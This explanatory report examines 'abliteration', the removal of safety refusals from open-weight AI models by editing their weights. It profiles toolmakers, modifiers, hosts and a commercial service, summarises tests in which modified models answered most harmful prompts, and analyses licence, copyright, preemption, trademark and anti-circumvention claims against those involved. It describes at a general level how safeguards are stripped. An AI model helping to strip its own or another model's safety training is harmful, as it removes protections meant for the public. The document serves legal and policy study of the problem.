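# Legal tools against people who remove safety training from open-weight AI models

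## What refusal removal is and who takes part in it

Refusal removal is the practice of changing a published AI model so that it stops turning down requests its developer considers harmful. It depends on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and edit. Meta, Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and others release such models after training them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon or a phishing page. Other people then remove the refusals, and many of them post the modified models online. Several bodies of law might apply, including copyright, product liability and criminal law, though most of that law long predates downloadable language models.

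### Weights, safety training and refusals

A language model produces text by running the user's words through a long series of calculations. The numbers used in those calculations, usually billions of them, are called the model's weights, and training sets their values. A developer first trains the model on a huge body of text and then gives it safety training, in which people show it which requests to refuse and which answers they prefer, and the weights change to match. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, describes uneven results, with harmful requests still getting through and users complaining about refusals of harmless ones.

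The refusals come from the same weights that give the model its knowledge of grammar and chemistry. They are not in a separate filter or behind a password, so anyone who holds the weights can weaken the refusals by editing those numbers or retraining the model. One common form of editing is called abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

Refusal removal differs from jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt to trick a model into answering a request it would otherwise refuse. The company that runs a closed model can often patch against jailbreaks. Refusal removal permanently changes the model, after which it usually answers plain requests.

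### Why the developer cannot see it or undo it

With a closed model, such as Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, the weights stay on the company's servers. The company can monitor requests, close an account, and correct a fault for every user at once. A developer that publishes weights gives up these controls. The model runs on the user's computer without an internet connection, so the developer never receives the requests.

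The developer cannot recall the model either. Every copy already downloaded keeps working, even if the developer deletes the original or releases a safer version. It is also hard to keep track of who has the model. Sokhansanj (2025) points out in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that people who repost a model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, need not ask for the login that the original developer required.

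### Four acts

Four kinds of conduct tend to go under the one name, and the law treats them differently.

1. **Private removal.** Someone downloads a model and strips its refusals on their own machine, without passing it on. The Financial Times did this for an investigation that also appeared as The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Its reporters needed less than ten minutes, and no specialist hardware, to do it to Meta's Llama 3.3.
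2. **Publishing the modified model.** Someone uploads the altered weights, which are still largely the original developer's numbers, for others to download.
3. **Distributing a removal tool.** Someone writes or shares software that automates the process. The software need not contain any of the developer's weights, since the user supplies the model.
4. **Using the result to do harm.** Someone commits a fraud, say, or plans an attack with a modified model's help.

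One person can do several of these things, but different people can easily do each of them. A fraudster can download a model that someone else has already modified. The person who modified it may never hear of the fraud, and the author of the software used to modify it may not know about the modification or the fraud.

### Who takes part

The original developer trained and released the model. In Sokhansanj's data, about half of the modified models derived from Meta's Llama family. The share derived from Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 16.6% of the modified models released before March 2025 to 32.1% of those released afterwards. If a right belongs only to the developer, then, it is often up to Meta whether to use it, and increasingly up to Alibaba, a Chinese company.

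The best-known toolmaker was Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who released a program called Heretic in 2025. It allowed people with little expertise to remove refusals, which had previously required specialists. Weidmann told NPR that AI models are tools, comparable to a search engine, and objected that a "very small set of entities" decides what they may output. He died in late November 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *German AI Researcher Found Dead In Locked Room At Bhopal Home* (2026). His program does not depend on him, since by April 2026 users of GitHub, the site where he published it, had made 1,781 copies of the project under their own accounts, according to Orr's *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (2026).

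Modifiers are harder to identify. Sokhansanj found 1,303 Hugging Face accounts offering models of this kind, most of which seemed to belong to individuals or small teams. The top 20 accounted for 85.8% of downloads, and a single account for 21.5%. This concentration could narrow the list of possible defendants, but several of the biggest accounts specialise in converting other people's models into formats that suit home computers, and someone who does only that may never have removed refusals from a model. It can also be hard to find out who runs an account. Sokhansanj traced one prominent account to a British company registration and could still offer only a tentative identification.

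Hosts store and distribute what others upload. Hugging Face holds most of the modified models, and GitHub holds Heretic. Both are well-known businesses with published rules. NPR pointed out that neither is a "black market", a term one US congressman used after a demonstration of such models. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code that could be used to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers.

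A commercial service sells the use of a modified model. Gizmodo describes Abliteration, a company founded in Palo Alto in 2025 that trades as Abliteration.ai. In September 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai had released the month before. According to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), the company removed the refusals itself and does not offer the altered weights for download. Customers send requests to its servers and pay for the answers. This arrangement fits none of the four acts neatly, because the company has carried out a removal and makes money from it but has published neither a model nor a tool. Unlike most modifiers, it has a name, an address and revenue. It could also watch for misuse and cut a customer off. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises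 "zero retention by default", so records of what customers asked may be scarce.

The end user is whoever types the request. End users may have made the modified model themselves, downloaded it or rented access to it, and only they know what they want it for.

### How many modified models there are

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU. By Weidmann's own figures, which he gave the Financial Times the same month, people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.

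Sokhansanj, who works at Drexel University and practises law in Los Angeles, made the most detailed count. He searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for 18 keywords, including "uncensored", "unrestricted" and "roleplay", and excluded image generators and other models that do not write text. By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608 repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total.

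His total is higher than NPR's later one because he counted a broader category. His keywords match models whose refusals were removed by retraining as well as abliterated ones, and a word like "roleplay" probably matches some models made mainly for fiction. He also counted repackaged copies of the same modified model separately. Downloads are an even less precise measure, because the same person may download a model again for each new machine and 837 of the repositories had no download figures. For scale, one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads, and the 8,608 repositories made up less than half of one per cent of everything on the site.

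A model with a label such as "uncensored" may still refuse some prompts, so Sokhansanj also put 50 prompts to a sample of 20 modified models and to five unmodified ones. The prompts covered fraud, disinformation, dangerous instructions and breaches of EU or Chinese rules, among other things. Another AI model, GPT-5, graded the answers, and its judgment of whether the model had complied matched his own in 99.7% of a sample of 300. On average, the modified models complied, fully or in part, with 80.0% of the prompts, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Model size made no consistent difference to compliance.

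Compliance varied considerably between models within each group. One unmodified model complied with 39% of the prompts, and some modified ones still refused fairly often. The sample was small and deliberately weighted towards large, recent models, so 80% is only a rough guide to the modified models available.

Orr, co-founder of Alice, a company that sells AI security services, reports that Alice ran Heretic on six models and then asked each one 110 questions about weapons, malware, phishing, child exploitation and violent extremism. The altered models complied with 96 to 100% of them, a higher figure than Sokhansanj's. One model had refused every question before the change and answered every one after it. Part of the gap between the two figures may come from the choice of models, because Alice altered its own with a recent tool while Sokhansanj used models that strangers had already uploaded,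 and the two tests also asked different questions.

Alice also worked with the Financial Times on its tests. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a gas attack, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. Google replied that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its models before release. Meta declined to comment.

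All of these tests measure whether a model is willing to answer, not whether its answer is useful. A model can answer a question about a weapon but get the chemistry wrong, or give only information that a search engine would have found. Accuracy and originality hardly matter for the stories about child abuse, because the text itself is the harm.

### What people use them for

There is little evidence of how people use these models, largely because the models run in private. NPR collected a few anecdotes. Several accounts on X said they had made pornography with abliterated models. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted AI help with scam calls got a recommendation for Heretic. These are things people said online, and nobody has shown that the explosives research or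 the scam calls led to anything.

Researchers have only begun to study how criminals use uncensored models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, describe their study as the first systematic one. They cite earlier research that found criminals increasingly running malicious services on these models. One difficulty they name is finding the models among the vast number on sites like Hugging Face.

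The best measurement of real requests covers image tools rather than language models. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics examined popular image tools on Hugging Face and set up some of its own to see what people would ask for. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and most of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. In 6.7% the target was a minor. The figures show what some users ask for when a tool is open to everyone and seems to have no limits. They are weak evidence of how people use language models, which attract different requests.

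Models without guardrails also have lawful uses. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that they can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said that police might use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks. NCITE itself uses such models in demonstrations. In April it showed members of Congress what they will produce (NCITE, 2026), and it held another demonstration on Capitol Hill in September.

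Abliteration.ai justifies its service as a tool for security testing. Its co-founder says that defenders need to model bad actors and "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Some security firms find such services useful, while others would rather retrain existing models themselves. The company offers customers an optional moderation layer, but when it launched in September, it had no robust identity checks and so had little way to tell defenders from attackers.

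### What to ask of any legal claim

The same modified model can be used in a police exercise or a fraud, so the legal options depend on who is complaining and about what. A fraud victim cannot sue over the copying of Meta's weights, because the copyright, if the weights are protected at all, belongs to Meta. Meta cannot sue for the victim's losses, but it can act on its own behalf, as it did when it sent a notice to Heretic. Prosecutors and regulators have powers that neither Meta nor the victim has.

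Some claims require proof only that the defendant copied something or broke a promise. In a claim for an injury, the claimant will usually have to show that removing the refusals made a difference, which is difficult because unmodified models complied with about one in five of Sokhansanj's prompts. For some offences, a prosecutor must also prove what the defendant knew or intended. That is easier against someone who planned an attack than against someone who uploaded a file that thousands of strangers then downloaded.

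The remedies a court can order matter just as much. It may award damages, but many modifiers are hobbyists who use pseudonyms and may have little money. It may order a host to take down a model, which makes the model harder to find but doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. In May 2026, Weidmann was already working on ways to keep Heretic available if the large sites began removing abliterated models.

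## Copyright in model weights and breach of licence terms

Most open-weight models come with a licence that sets out what people may do with them. If the licence forbids removing the model's refusals, someone who removes them may have breached a contract, infringed copyright, or both. The developer's chances of winning a claim depend on the model, where that person got it, and whether anyone owns copyright in the weights.

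### What the licences forbid

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model for free, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for permission first. The contract includes the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which bans any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", as well as facilitating such action. Meta's policy for its Chameleon model contains nearly the same ban.

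This wording plainly seems to cover refusal removal, but a modifier could argue otherwise. The licence grants the rights to "use" Llama and to "make modifications" to it separately, and only the user's "use" has to comply with the policy. A court would probably read "use" broadly, because otherwise the ban on removing safety measures would have very little effect. A modifier could also point to the model's download page, where Meta describes developers as being in the driver's seat to "tailor safety for their use case" and says it worked to reduce refusals of harmless requests. Someone who removed only needless refusals might say Meta had invited this, but they could hardly say so if they had removed every refusal.

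The word "intentionally" also matters, because people can weaken a model's refusals by accident when they retrain it for an innocent purpose, and that does not breach Meta's policy. Researchers who want to remove safeguards can ask for permission, and Meta promises in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* to consider requests case by case.

NVIDIA has changed the guardrail terms in its model licences several times. The terms NVIDIA (2024) published in June 2024 did not mention guardrails. By April 2025, NVIDIA had added a clause under which users automatically lost all rights to a model if they bypassed a safety guardrail or reduced its efficacy. The clause did not require intent, so careless retraining could have ended the licence. In October, NVIDIA (2025) exempted users who replaced the guardrail with a "substantially similar" one. In April 2026, NVIDIA (2026) issued a new agreement with no guardrail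 clause and an irrevocable licence, which ends only if the user brings certain copyright or patent lawsuits.

Commercial pressure may explain why NVIDIA dropped the guardrail restriction. *NVIDIA Updates Nemotron 3 122B License, Removes Deployment Restrictions*, a short item drawn from a Reddit forum, reports that NVIDIA removed the restriction from one of its largest models after it had put users off. This is weak evidence of motive, though it is consistent with the text of the new agreement. NVIDIA also has a "community" licence that still prohibits bypassing guardrails.

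Many other developers use one of two standard open-source licences, Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let people change the work however they like, provided they keep certain notices. The table lists terms by release because one company may license two models differently.

| Release and terms | Is refusal removal forbidden? | Effect of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (April 2025), Meta's own licence | Yes, if intentional | Meta may terminate, and the user must then delete the model |
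| Gemma 3 (March 2025), Google's own terms | Yes, the use policy bars attempts to circumvent safety filters | Google may terminate |
| NVIDIA Open Model License, April 2025 version | Yes | Licence ends automatically |
| NVIDIA Open Model License, October 2025 version | Yes, unless a similar guardrail replaces the old one | Licence ends automatically |
| NVIDIA Open Model Agreement (April 2026) | No | Removal breaches nothing |
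| Muse Glimmer (August 2026), Apache 2.0 | No | Removal breaches nothing |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss (August 2025), Alibaba's Qwen3 (April 2025) and Mistral Small 3 (January 2025), Apache 2.0 | No | Removal breaches nothing |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), MIT | No | Removal breaches nothing |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025), modified MIT | No, the added term only requires very large commercial services to display the model's name | Removal breaches nothing |

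Meta has one of the most direct bans on refusal removal, but according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), it has now released its Muse Glimmer model under Apache 2.0, which contains no such ban. A developer can post a usage policy alongside a permissive licence, but then it has to show that the user agreed to the policy.

For a large and growing share of modified models, the original developer has no claim for breach of licence. The version of GLM-5.3 that Abliteration.ai sells access to, with its refusals removed, may be one of them. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* page, which covers a model from the same family, lists NVIDIA's new agreement and the MIT licence, and neither forbids removing safeguards. If the model that Abliteration.ai altered was released under similar terms, Z.ai has no licence claim over the removal of its refusals.

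### Whether a download makes a contract

Where the licence does contain a ban, the developer must first show that the modifier agreed to it. The fullest study of the question is by Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that US courts now find agreement online quite easily. They cite *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, sorted online terms by how the user meets them:

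- **Clickwrap** makes the user click to accept the terms. Courts enforce it.
- **Browsewrap** puts the terms somewhere on the site and treats any use of the site as acceptance. Courts do not enforce it.
- **Sign-in wrap** puts a notice beside a button, so that anyone who continues supposedly accepts. It falls somewhere in between.

The official Llama download uses a clickwrap agreement. Users must give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation, and click "I Accept". A modifier who gives a false name has still agreed to the licence, although Meta will have trouble finding them.

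Both Meta and NVIDIA also claim to bind anyone who uses or distributes the model, but that claim is much weaker if the user never clicked to accept the terms. Most courts want proof that the user had reasonable notice of the terms, and a licence file among dozens of others in a download folder may not be enough. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence altered or missing, in which case there may be no notice at all.

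### Covenants and conditions

If the modifier did agree, how the licence frames the ban determines whether the developer can sue for copyright infringement or only for breach of contract.

A copyright licence permits acts, such as copying, that would otherwise infringe. Terms that limit this permission are called conditions. A person who breaks a condition is copying without permission and can be sued for infringement. Other terms, called covenants, are separate promises. A person who breaks a covenant may owe damages for breach of contract but keeps the permission to copy.

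Two appeals court decisions illustrate the difference between a condition and a covenant. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a hobbyist had released free model railway software under a licence that required anyone redistributing it to credit the authors and describe their changes. A company used his files in its own product without doing so. The Federal Circuit held that these terms were conditions, which he could enforce through copyright even though he charged nothing. *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned the online game *World of Warcraft*, whose terms banned "bots" that play on a person's behalf. The Ninth Circuit held that the ban was a covenant. It said that breaching a term can be infringement only if the term is linked to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting the work, and that players who ran a bot did not infringe those rights.

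Under that test, a ban on removing refusals is easier to enforce through copyright than most rules in a use policy, because removing refusals involves altering the weights and saving a new version, which looks like adaptation. A person who asks Llama to write malware is only running the model, much as the players were only playing a game.

The wording still matters, and Meta's is not ideal for a copyright claim. Under its licence, users "must" follow the policy, and Meta "may terminate" if they don't. That suggests the permission continues until Meta ends it, as it would after the breach of a covenant. Once Meta has terminated, the user has to delete the model, and any further copying would be unlicensed. NVIDIA's October 2025 licence made the whole grant of rights "explicitly conditioned on Your full compliance" and ended it automatically when a user bypassed a guardrail. This is much closer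 to *Jacobsen*, but NVIDIA has since abandoned that approach in its new agreement.

Whether a licence term is a condition or only a contractual promise can greatly affect how much the licensor recovers. A US copyright owner who registers a work in time can ask for statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, without proving any loss. Contract law offers nothing comparable. But a licensor can claim these damages for breach of a condition only if copyright protects the model weights.

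### Whether anyone owns the weights

Henderson and Lemley think that in most cases nobody owns copyright in model weights. Their first reason is that US copyright requires a human author. In 2023 guidance, the US Copyright Office said that a person must have had "creative control" over a work and must have "actually formed" its expressive elements. It compared someone who prompts an AI system to a client who describes a picture to an artist but leaves the artist to decide how to carry out the instructions. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023), a federal court agreed that an image made entirely by a machine had no author, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2025.

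The same reasoning seems to apply to training. The developer chooses the data and the method, and then an automated process sets billions of weights. Nobody at Meta decided that a particular weight should be 0.1. Henderson and Lemley consider the developer's control over the result at least as abstract as that of a person typing a prompt.

Their other reason is that weights have no purpose except to determine how a computer turns an input into an output. US copyright does not protect a process, system or method of operation, however its inventor writes it down, and courts have repeatedly refused to protect the purely functional parts of ordinary software.

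The best reply compares weights to object code, the ones and zeros into which a computer converts a program before running it. People can't read object code and it exists only to operate a machine, yet in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) an appeals court held that copyright protects it. A modifier also takes the entire file of weights, whereas the defendants in the cases on functional software had mostly taken a small part of a program, such as the commands needed to make another product compatible.

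Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote by hand, while model weights are not. This seems right for most training, in which a model learns from a vast collection of other people's writing. It is less obviously right for safety training, where the developer's staff may write example answers and choose which responses the model should prefer. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers can steer a model's behaviour, citing researchers who trained one to take particular political viewpoints, but they don't think such steering amounts to writing the weights.

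A developer that based its claim on safety training would face another difficulty. Removing refusals takes away some of the behaviour that its staff shaped, so the modified file would contain less of the developer's supposed authorship than the original. Most of what remained would come from the automated part of training.

There are other routes to ownership, though none looks promising:

- **The choice of training data.** Copyright can protect a creative selection of material even when the items belong to other people. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), however, the Supreme Court held that an alphabetical phone directory was not creative enough. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and filter it automatically. Deliberate filtering choices might earn some protection for the dataset, but the weights would still have to be substantially similar to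 it, which a file of numbers rarely is.
- **Memorised text.** A developer could write some text of its own, train the model to memorise it, and argue that the weights contain a copy. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company would try. Authors who are suing AI developers say that models contain copies of their books, and a developer would be conceding their point.
- **The accompanying software.** The code that runs a model probably does have copyright. But other programs can run the same weights, so a modifier has no need to copy it.

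In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (November 2025), the High Court in London held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. A week later, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held that a model's weights reproduced song lyrics it had memorised. Both were first-instance decisions about the rights of people whose work was used in training, and neither settled whether the developer owns the weights.

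Henderson and Lemley have the stronger argument in the United States, though the object-code cases give a developer a respectable counterargument. The Copyright Office could also consider the question before a court does, because a US developer generally needs the Office's decision on registering its work before it can sue. The Office would apply its own rule on human authorship.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

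British law is more favourable to developers on one point. When a computer generates a work without a human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation as the author. A company that assembled the data, hardware and staff for a training run fits that description well. Protection lasts 50 years.

The company would still have to show that weights are the right kind of work. It might call them a computer program or a table, both of which British law classes as literary works. A literary work must also be original, and in *THJ Systems v. Sheridan* (2023) the Court of Appeal confirmed that this means an author's own intellectual creation. It is hard to see how something with no human author could pass that test. Section 9(3) may also be removed, since the government consulted on this in December 2024.

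The European Union has no equivalent provision, and ordinary copyright there also depends on a human author's creative choices. Henderson and Lemley cite Begoña Gonzalez Otero, who raises similar doubts about models under EU copyright law, and Sancho McCann, who does so for Canada.

The EU does have a separate right in databases, which rewards investment and does not require creativity. It protects someone who has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database. Training a large model certainly costs enough, but the right has at least three limits that matter here:

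1. A database must consist of independent items that people can access individually. A single weight means nothing without the others.
2. The investment must go into collecting material that already exists. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the EU's top court refused to count money spent on creating the data, and training creates the weights.
3. The right belongs to makers based in the EU. Mistral, a French company, could qualify, but a US or Chinese developer generally could not.

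A developer may well have a database right in a carefully assembled training set, but this right is little help against a modifier, because the modifier downloads only the weights.

### When copyright law overrides the contract

A developer with no copyright in its model weights can still sue for breach of the licence contract. In the United States, it then faces a further obstacle called preemption, because contract law is state law and federal law can displace it. The question is whether a company can use a contract to forbid copying that the federal Copyright Act allows.

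The Copyright Act expressly displaces state-law rights that are "equivalent" to copyright. Most courts ask whether the state claim requires proof of an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. They disagree about whether a person's agreement to a contract counts as such an element.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold uncopyrighted telephone listings on disc under terms that barred commercial use. A customer put them online commercially, and the Seventh Circuit enforced the terms against him. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because copyright binds everyone while a contract binds only those who make it. Courts that follow *ProCD* almost never find that the Copyright Act displaces a contract.

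The Second Circuit took a different view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius ran a website where fans transcribed song lyrics, and accused Google of displaying its transcriptions in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. The court threw out the claim because the terms tried to control copying, which copyright law governs. A developer that has no copyright in its weights but forbids people to copy or adapt them could easily lose for the same reason.

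A state claim can also fail because it would frustrate the purposes of copyright law, even if the state-law right is not strictly equivalent to copyright. Judge William Alsup relied on this principle in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in which X sued a company for collecting and selling X users' public posts. X did not own the posts, and the judge objected that it was trying to create a private copyright system through its terms. He found that the claims would give X a new power to exclude others, override the public's right of fair use, and restrict material that Congress had left free. He would have treated state privacy laws differently, because they serve a purpose outside copyright.

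Henderson and Lemley use these cases to separate two kinds of terms in AI licences. Terms that ban people from training a competing model are likely to be the hardest to enforce. They control copying to protect a business, and they come from companies that trained their own models on other people's writing and call it fair use. Terms against harmful uses are more likely to be enforced. A ban on impersonating real people, for example, concerns privacy and deception more than copying, so a judge who cares about public policy has good reason to enforce it.

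A ban on refusal removal forbids altering the weights, and adaptation is one of the rights that copyright law reserves to copyright owners. That overlap helps the developer under *MDY v. Blizzard* if the weights have copyright, but weakens its contract claim if they do not. Meta could say that it has no wish to control adaptation in general, since the ban's purpose is plainly safety and the Llama licence allows almost every other kind of modification, but the ban still restricts adaptation. A rule against using a model to write malware is a poor copyright condition but has a better chance of surviving as a contract term.

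The outcome would depend partly on the court. Under *ProCD* the ban would probably stand, but in the Second Circuit it would be at serious risk of being overridden. The Llama licence requires disputes to be heard in California, where the law is unclear. In 2017 Guy Rub, a law professor, counted the Ninth Circuit among the courts that do not override contracts, but Henderson and Lemley now say that it has "perhaps" moved towards overriding them. Judge Alsup sat in a California trial court, so his ruling does not bind other judges there. Courts are also more willing to enforce a contract that includes a promise to pay, but the Llama licence is free for nearly everyone.

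In *Dunlap v. G&L Holding* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit held that the Copyright Act does not displace state-law claims about ideas, because ideas lie outside the subject matter of copyright. If weights are uncopyrightable because they are a mere process, a developer could argue that the Act does not displace state-law claims about them either. But Henderson and Lemley consider *Dunlap* an outlier that conflicts with the statute, and most courts hold that the Act can displace claims over material it does not protect.

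### People who never agreed

Even if the licence is an enforceable contract, it binds only the people who agreed to it, whereas copyright can be enforced against anyone. Someone who downloads a Meta model from a third party has no contract with Meta unless the licence file that came with the model was prominent enough to create one.

Open-weight licences encourage people to pass models on, which makes the terms hard to enforce against later recipients. Meta requires anyone who redistributes Llama to include a copy of the agreement. Meta could sue a person who breaches this requirement, but the lawsuit would not help against the next person, who received a file with no terms attached. Courts have sometimes allowed restrictions on software to bind later recipients, but they dislike such restrictions, especially when the company imposing them does not own what it is restricting.

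Ordinary open-source licences rely on copyright to bind downstream users. Anyone who copies the software needs the owner's permission, and only the licence gives it, so a downstream user must accept its terms or infringe. If copyright does not cover weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, and the downstream user can ignore the licence.

The same gap protects many toolmakers, who may never have accepted a Llama licence. A toolmaker who tested a program on an official copy of Llama is at greater legal risk, because Meta's policy also forbids facilitating the removal of safety measures. Commercial hosts may leave compliance to customers. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* lists the licences for the models on its service, including Llama's, and makes each customer responsible for following them.

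### What the developer could recover

Damages for breach of contract are meant to put the claimant where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Meta gives Llama away, so it loses no fee when a user breaks the terms. It might claim that a modified model damaged its reputation, but it would have to separate the harm done by that model from the harm done by thousands of others. A court might well award only a token sum. When Henderson and Lemley published their article in 2025, they knew of no developer that had asked a court to enforce such terms, although Meta has sent takedown notices.

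The indemnity may be the most valuable promise in the licence, although it does not concern safeguards. Users agree to cover Meta's losses if a third party brings a claim arising from their use or distribution of Llama. If a fraud victim sued Meta over a modified model, Meta could try to recover its losses from the modifier. Few hobbyists could pay, but a company might be able to. If Meta had already terminated the licence, the modifier could dispute any claim that arose later, because the section containing the indemnity is not among those the agreement lists as remaining in force after termination.

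An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, would be more useful than money. A judge could order a modifier to delete the model and take down the copies they control. NVIDIA's licences expressly allow either side to seek urgent injunctions in any country. But an injunction would bind only the modifier and people acting with them.

### Names and trade secrets

Trademark law protects a model's name, so a claim does not depend on who owns the weights. A developer can object if people are likely to think that it made or approved a modified model. This is harder for Meta, which requires anyone who distributes a model built from Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name, and licenses the trademark for that purpose. Someone who posts an uncensored Llama under such a name is therefore complying with that requirement. If Meta terminated the licence, it could demand a new name,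 but the modifier could generally still say truthfully that the model derives from Llama. NVIDIA's licence and Apache 2.0 grant no trademark rights beyond what is needed to describe where the work came from. In any of these cases, a successful trademark claim would change how the model is labelled but leave the modified weights online.

Trade secret law helps even less. It protects valuable information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and a developer that publishes its weights has disclosed them. Henderson and Lemley explain that a claim over material shared with the public would need an enforceable contract requiring secrecy, whereas an open-weight licence permits sharing. Training data and methods that the developer kept to itself can remain secret, but a modifier doesn't need them.

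### A direct download and a re-uploaded copy

In a hypothetical case, two people in California, Dana and Marek, each remove the refusals from Llama 4 Scout and post the result. Dana got the model from Meta's official page, where she entered her name and clicked "I Accept". Marek got a copy that someone else had uploaded, without clicking to accept any terms.

Dana has a contract with Meta, and she broke it when she deliberately removed the model's refusals. Meta can identify her if she gave her real name. Her best defence is that federal copyright law preempts the contract claim. If that fails, Meta can terminate her licence and ask a court to make her delete the model, though it will struggle to prove a loss.

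Marek's case depends first on what he saw. One re-uploaded copy of Llama 4 Scout reproduces text from Meta's *Model Information*, including a sentence that allows developers to fine-tune the model for more languages if they comply with the licence and use policy. Meta could argue that this sentence put him on notice of the terms. He could reply that a condition in a note about languages, halfway down a long page, gives no better notice than browsewrap. He would have a good chance of winning that point, and if he did, Meta would have no contract to enforce against him.

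Copyright could reverse Dana's and Marek's positions. If a court held that Meta owns the weights, Dana could argue that she had permission to copy and modify them until Meta withdrew it, and that violating the use policy was only a breach of contract, not copyright infringement. If Marek relied on Meta's licence, he would be accepting the ban on refusal removal, and if he denied having a licence, he would have had no permission to copy the model.

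## Anti-circumvention and computer-misuse law

Two kinds of law could apply to a modifier who, like Marek, never agreed to a licence. Anti-circumvention law forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, and computer-misuse law forbids accessing computers or data without permission. Removing a model's safeguards sounds a little like both. The main US statutes are section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law from 1986.

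### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 protects the digital locks, or technological protection measures, that copyright owners put on their works. An access control, such as the password on a music streaming service, keeps people from getting to a work without permission. A copy control protects one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, usually by stopping people from copying a work they can already see or hear. The U.S. Copyright Office's *A Legal Overview of Section 1201* (2026) notes that one lock can do both, as the encryption on DVDs does.

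| Provision | What it forbids | Type of lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1201(a)(1) | Getting around the lock | Access control |
| 1201(a)(2) | Making or supplying tools or services for getting around it | Access control |
| 1201(b) | Making or supplying tools or services for getting around it | Copy control |

Section 1201 does not prohibit getting around a copy control. Congress left that gap on purpose, according to a brief by the AI music companies Suno and Udio quoted in Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201*. Copying is sometimes fair use, and a ban would have let copyright owners stop that copying too. A person who breaks a copy control may still infringe copyright by making the copy.

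The judge in *UMG v. Suno*, a dispute over music that Suno downloaded from YouTube, recently set out what a claimant has to show under 1201(a)(1). As Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, explained, the defendant must have circumvented a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. With the statutory definitions added, there are four elements:

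1. **A protected work.** Copyright must cover whatever lies behind the lock.
2. **Effective control of access.** In its ordinary operation, the measure must require "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can get to the work.
3. **Circumvention.** The defendant must have descrambled or decrypted the work, or otherwise avoided, bypassed, removed, deactivated or impaired the measure.
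4. **No authority.** The copyright owner must not have permitted it.

The bans on tools apply if a tool's primary purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the toolmaker marketed it for circumvention. The claimant does not have to show that the toolmaker personally broke any lock.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue. A court can order the defendant to stop, and the claimant can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each tool supplied, without proving a loss. The court can triple the damages for someone who offends again within three years. Wilful violation for commercial gain is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000 for a first offence.

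These sums are much smaller than the $150,000 per work available for wilful copyright infringement, but if a court counted every download of a removal tool separately, 1,000 downloads would cost the toolmaker between $200,000 and $2.5 million. Toolmakers may never have accepted a model licence, so section 1201, if it applied, would be one of the few direct claims against them.

### Applying the elements to refusals

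An anti-circumvention claim requires a copyrighted work, and copyright may not cover model weights at all. The claim also requires that the person acted without the copyright owner's authority, which depends on the licence the model was released under. Apache 2.0 and MIT permit modification, so someone who removes refusals from a Qwen model has the owner's authority to do it. Meta's licence withholds that authority.

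The third element favours the developer. A modifier alters the weights to stop the model's refusals from working, and "remove", "deactivate" and "impair" describe this fairly well. They fit it better than they fit jailbreaking, which leaves the model unchanged.

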